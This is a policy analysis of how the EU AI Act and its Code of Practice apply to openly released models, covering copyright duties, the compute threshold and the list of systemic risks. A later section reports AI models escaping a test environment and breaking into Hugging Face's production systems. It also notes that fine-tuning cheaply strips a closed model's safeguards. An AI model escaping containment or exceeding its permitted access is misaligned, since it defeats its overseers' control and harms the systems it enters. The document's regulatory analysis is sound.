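The main reason for keeping the copyright and data duties for open models, given in the Act's preamble, is that releasing a model under an open licence doesn't necessarily reveal what it was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright. Longpre and colleagues' finding that disclosure has declined among popular open models supports this. An author whose book was used without permission also has the same complaint whether the developer sells the model or gives it away.

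COMMUNIA's *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* reports that rightsholders opposed even a softer duty, which would have applied to all developers, to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to ensure lawful access to works. They thought it would weaken their protection. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, also opposed the measure because it thought the duty might narrow the right to mine texts and data.

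COMMUNIA agreed with Kaffee and the co-authors about public disclosure, and wanted developers to list their crawlers, the piracy sites they exclude and the opt-out signals they respect. Under the final Code, developers must publish information about their crawlers and the measures they use to respect opt-outs.

In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) are more sceptical of developers' complaints in general, arguing that companies often call new rules unworkable and then comply. Google, for example, said it couldn't handle requests under the right to be forgotten, but now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. This is a reason to be cautious about companies' own predictions of compliance costs. But Nemitz and Oueslati are writing about large US firms, and Google's ability to process removal requests doesn't show that a volunteer group could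 do the same.

Developers can also choose not to sign the Code, but they must then show compliance in another way, which Nemitz and Oueslati expect to take considerable effort. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all large developers of open-weight models, had not signed by January 2026, according to Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### Open models and digital sovereignty

In *Open Source AI* (2025), Kaffee also argues that open models are a foundation of digital sovereignty, meaning a country's or region's ability to control its own digital infrastructure, data and technology.

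A public body that rents access to a closed model can't inspect its training data or correct its biases, and depends on the supplier for continued access and stable prices. The body can run an open model on its own servers, keep sensitive data within its jurisdiction and train the model further on local languages or laws. Small firms and researchers can do the same, so more people can build on advanced models instead of only using them. Kaffee's examples include Sarvam-M, which handles Indian languages, and SmolVLM, which can run on modest hardware because it is small.

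There is a strong case that open weights help users host and adapt models, because users need only the weights and the developer can't withdraw a copy they already have. The case that open weights help with inspection is weaker, and Kaffee accepts that open-weight models help only "to a more limited extent" than open-source ones. Inspection therefore depends on the public documentation that Kaffee and co-authors asked for in their comments on the Code.

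Kaffee's suggestion that Europe's sovereignty depends on open models is less clear. Kaffee relies on examples and gives no figures on how many public bodies have switched or what they saved. Running large models locally also takes chips and data centres, which an open licence doesn't provide. A country that can keep using today's model may still depend on a foreign company for the next one.

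## Do the systemic-risk rules suit openly released models?

The systemic-risk rules fit open models fairly well before release but poorly afterwards, because a developer can't withdraw a model that anyone can copy. Kaffee and the co-authors instead objected mainly to the list of risks that every provider in this tier must assess. They reasonably criticized the lack of agreed tests, but events in 2026 undercut their dismissal of loss of control.

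### The 10^25 threshold

A model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure, based on criteria such as its size, its benchmark results and how widely people in the EU use it. Either way, the provider loses the open-source exemption.

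The European Commission's *Article 52* requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that they will meet it. They can argue in the notification that their model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the full duties apply. Osborne and colleagues suggest that this route might suit very large models built mainly as research artefacts.

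The formula used earlier puts a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens below the threshold:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

It would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The research group Epoch AI gives the same estimate.

In August 2025, Osborne and colleagues knew of no open-source model with systemic risk. Llama doesn't count as open source because of Meta's licence. But NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B may already have been an example, since Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and NVIDIA's licence allows commercial use, modification and redistribution.

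The best candidate in late 2026 is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It uses 104.2 billion parameters for each token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, so it would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens. Its predecessor used 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Moonshot trained K3 on the same amount of data, the training would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3% below the threshold.

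That is too close to the threshold to settle with the formula alone. The formula leaves out part of the model's attention mechanism, which added about 2% for the model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and training after the main run also counts. K3 has therefore probably crossed the threshold, but confirming this would require its token count. Whether it is open source under the Act would depend on its licence. K3 could also qualify as a systemic-risk model on capability alone. In July 2026 it ranked third on a leading index of model performance, according to *Kimi K3*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects.

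### How many companies are covered?

Neither Hugging Face article on the Code includes a call for a different threshold. But in March 2025 Kaffee and the co-author doubted the official expectation that the systemic-risk rules would cover only "5-15 companies". They saw small, focused teams reaching state-of-the-art performance by building on open models and tools.

The official estimate was reasonable at the time. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models above the threshold, from 12 developers, some of which may not offer their models in the EU. The estimate seemed less likely to stay accurate. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They asked the Commission to make it quicker to contest the presumption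 and to consider raising the threshold, which was still 10^25 FLOP a year later.

Kaffee and the co-author were therefore right to doubt the estimate, but small, efficient teams are not the most obvious reason to doubt it. Efficient training helps keep a model below a compute threshold, as Kimi K2 shows. Such teams are more likely to come under the rules because of their models' capabilities than because of training compute, and the Act gives the Commission more discretion when it assesses capabilities.

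### The dispute over the list of risks

The Code's first draft listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. In December 2024, Jernite and Kaffee argued on Hugging Face's site that large-scale harm was most likely to come from companies widely deploying immature models, a risk the list omitted.

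They started from the Act's preamble, which mentions major accidents and disruption of critical sectors. Faulty AI-written code could cause an outage like the one a CrowdStrike software update caused in 2024. A model that summarises people's histories could lead an agency to deny them benefits. The draft focused instead on malicious users and remote or poorly defined hazards.

Jernite and Kaffee thought the drafters had chosen these categories partly because large developers already used them in their own safety policies and would readily agree to them. But those companies had defined and measured the risks with little outside scrutiny. Small developers rely on shared research, and it's hard to share work on a risk that nobody has clearly defined.

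They proposed three categories instead:

| Risk | Example | Research to support |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate deployment in critical settings | Widespread outages from failures in AI-generated code | Formal checks of AI-enabled systems; how biases combine across uses |
| Information security problems caused by scale | Large breaches of personal data | Ways to train on less personal data; tests of what models can infer about people |
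| Much larger-scale abuse | Hackers searching huge amounts of data for weaknesses | Benchmarks that compare useful and harmful performance |

Independent researchers would study these risks, perhaps coordinated by the AI Office's scientific panel, while developers supplied information and applied the findings.

The proposal is closer to harms that have already happened, but it isn't obviously easier to test. For example, there is no standard way to measure how biases combine when many agencies use the same model, and the third category overlaps heavily with cyber offence. The proposal also fits awkwardly with the Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, but even a weak model can break a benefits system if an agency relies on it too much. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems seem a better place to deal with that risk.

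The second draft reduced the list to five risks, and the third to four: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, "harmful manipulation" and loss of control. Discrimination was no longer on the compulsory list. Jernite and Kaffee had considered it one of the better-grounded categories, but the March 2025 comments don't mention the change.

In those comments, Kaffee and the co-author accepted cyber offence as a systemic risk because developers could describe specific ways an attack might cause harm, measure whether a model helped and try to reduce the danger. Testing would be expensive for small teams at first, but they could lower the cost by working together. In December, Jernite and Kaffee had been more sceptical, questioning how well cyber risk could be linked to measurable features of a model.

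They rejected the other three:

- On biological weapons, they cited a study that found no immediate risk from current language models or biological design tools.
- On manipulation, they saw no convincing evidence that better models played a major role in spreading misinformation on platforms. The draft also left developers to decide what counted as "harmful" and as "manipulation".
- They considered loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. The research cited in its support came mainly from companies that benefit from their models seeming powerful, and it disclosed too little about the systems tested.

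Kaffee and a co-author concluded that nobody could show due diligence on these risks by following an established scientific consensus. A large company could still produce results that were "somewhat thematically related" to the risks, but a small open team that depended on shared, well-founded methods could not.

The opening summary of the comments objects to "two of the most problematic categories" without identifying them, while the body objects to three. As a fallback, a footnote suggests moving the contested risks to the draft's optional list until the next review in two years. Large developers could then keep studying them without small ones having to.

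The weakest part of this argument is the claim that due diligence is impossible without consensus. A developer can run the best available tests, publish the method and explain what remains uncertain. The biology study that Kaffee and the co-author quoted also called for more work on how future models could increase the risk, which is a reason to keep testing.

Their point about unequal treatment is stronger. If a company defines a risk, designs the test and marks its own results, outsiders can't easily tell whether passing means anything. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* raised a similar problem, citing harmful manipulation as an example of how much the draft left to the provider's judgement.

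### What the final Code requires

The final Code kept all four risks and made none of them optional. Developers must define measurable levels of capability for each of the four, but for other risks they can use different criteria if such levels don't suit. The Code therefore sets its strictest measurement requirements for some of the risks that Kaffee and the co-author thought nobody could yet measure.

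Some of the concerns from December appear elsewhere in the Code, which requires developers to consider major accidents, critical infrastructure, privacy and discrimination when they look for further risks. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, which probably rules out many ordinary deployment failures.

Small and medium-sized companies can write less detailed reports, give one board member the oversight role that larger firms give a committee, and ask the AI Office for support with outside evaluations. They still have to assess all four risks. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, and developers normally need independent evaluators as well. Developers who search early and find nobody qualified can go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty.

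A developer can avoid some of this work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been assessed or was on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and pose no materially different danger. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including access to its weights. A well-documented open model could therefore serve as a reference and help small teams comply, but not if their model scores materially higher than every suitable reference.

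The Code makes several allowances for open release:

- A developer's duty to protect the weights from theft ends when it publishes them.
- The duty doesn't apply at all if a more capable model is already available for download.
- Publishing the weights is one way to give independent evaluators the access they need.

Other parts of the Code are harder to apply to open models. A developer's safety measures must be robust enough for the way it releases the model, including against fine-tuning meant to remove them. Developers must also monitor how people use the model and withdraw or recall it if necessary. The developer of an open model can watch public forums and collect reports. But it can't see what happens on other people's computers or delete their copies, so in practice it has to settle most safety questions before release.

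### Loss of control and biological risk since 2025

In July 2026, OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. This was at least a limited case of loss of control, which the final Code defines as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The comparison with science fiction, which was qualified with "to the best of our knowledge", is no longer accurate.

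The incident does less to weaken the rest of the argument. A single incident doesn't provide an agreed test for loss of control, and this one was also an example of cyber offence, which Kaffee and the co-author had accepted as a serious risk. It also doesn't show that open models are more dangerous, because the models involved belonged to a closed developer.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) used the incident to make a case for open models. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked their requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own servers, which also kept the attacker's data and Hugging Face's credentials in-house. The company advised other defenders to have such a model ready, but added that this was not an argument against safety measures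 on hosted models. This was Hugging Face's position, not necessarily Kaffee's.

The case is good evidence that open models can help defenders, but it is only one case. Providers could solve part of the problem by giving vetted security teams access with fewer filters, but those teams would still have to send sensitive data to another company. GLM-5.2 was also not the most capable model available. The case therefore supports keeping strong open models available more than releasing every frontier model as soon as it is ready.

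Experts in 2025 still disagreed about how urgent the danger of biological weapons was. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compared two reports. The US National Academies found that specialised biological design tools could not yet produce pandemic-level pathogens on their own. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked mainly at language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert-level performance in biology. Both institutions concluded that creating a biological threat still took substantial expertise.

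This supports the March claim that models posed little immediate danger. It doesn't support leaving biological risk out of the compulsory list for two years when capabilities were changing quickly. Özcan and colleagues also noted that Anthropic had flagged its Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk in this area, while an updated open-weight model from DeepSeek scored higher on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the comparison is better evidence that specific tests are needed than that DeepSeek's model was dangerous.

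### Releasing models that nobody can recall

In July 2026, Interconnects estimated that Kimi K3 had cut open-weight models' lag behind closed ones from 6–9 months to 3–5 months.

Interconnects calls this lag a "natural buffer", because people can find and fix problems with closed models before similar capabilities become freely available. According to the newsletter, most risks from open models had been exaggerated so far but were likely to grow. Three to five months is not much time to test a new capability and prepare defences, particularly if the companies that find a danger share little about it.

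Özcan and colleagues propose graded release, in which most models would remain open to everyone. If a model exceeded agreed safety thresholds but was valuable for science, verified researchers could download it, or a wider group could use it in a controlled environment without getting the weights. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already restrict access in this way. Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds. Some models might never be safe enough to release openly.

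Graded release gives developers time to discover problems while they can still limit access. But one leaked copy would defeat it, and a developer elsewhere could release a comparable model without restrictions. Graded release would also need agreed evidence, which Kaffee and the co-authors said was missing. Without that evidence, the largest companies could set the thresholds to suit themselves.

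In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restrictions may push users towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and other channels that are harder to monitor. Gomes also notes that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of closed models. In one experiment, researchers did this to an OpenAI model through OpenAI's paid service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20.

This weakens the idea that closed models are safe, but a company that hosts a model can still block an abusive customer or change the service for everyone. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but can't make anyone switch to it.

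Gomes is more persuasive on a problem De Gregorio also raised. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute, so the people who do it rarely become providers. Raising or lowering the 10^25 threshold wouldn't fix this. The original developer has to consider such changes before release, and other laws have to deal with people who misuse the modified model.

The Act at least doesn't discourage graded release for the most powerful models. Models in the systemic-risk tier don't qualify for the open-source exemption, so their developers can't lose it by limiting downloads to approved researchers. A developer that did this with a model below that tier would lose the exemption, because the licence would no longer let everyone use the model.
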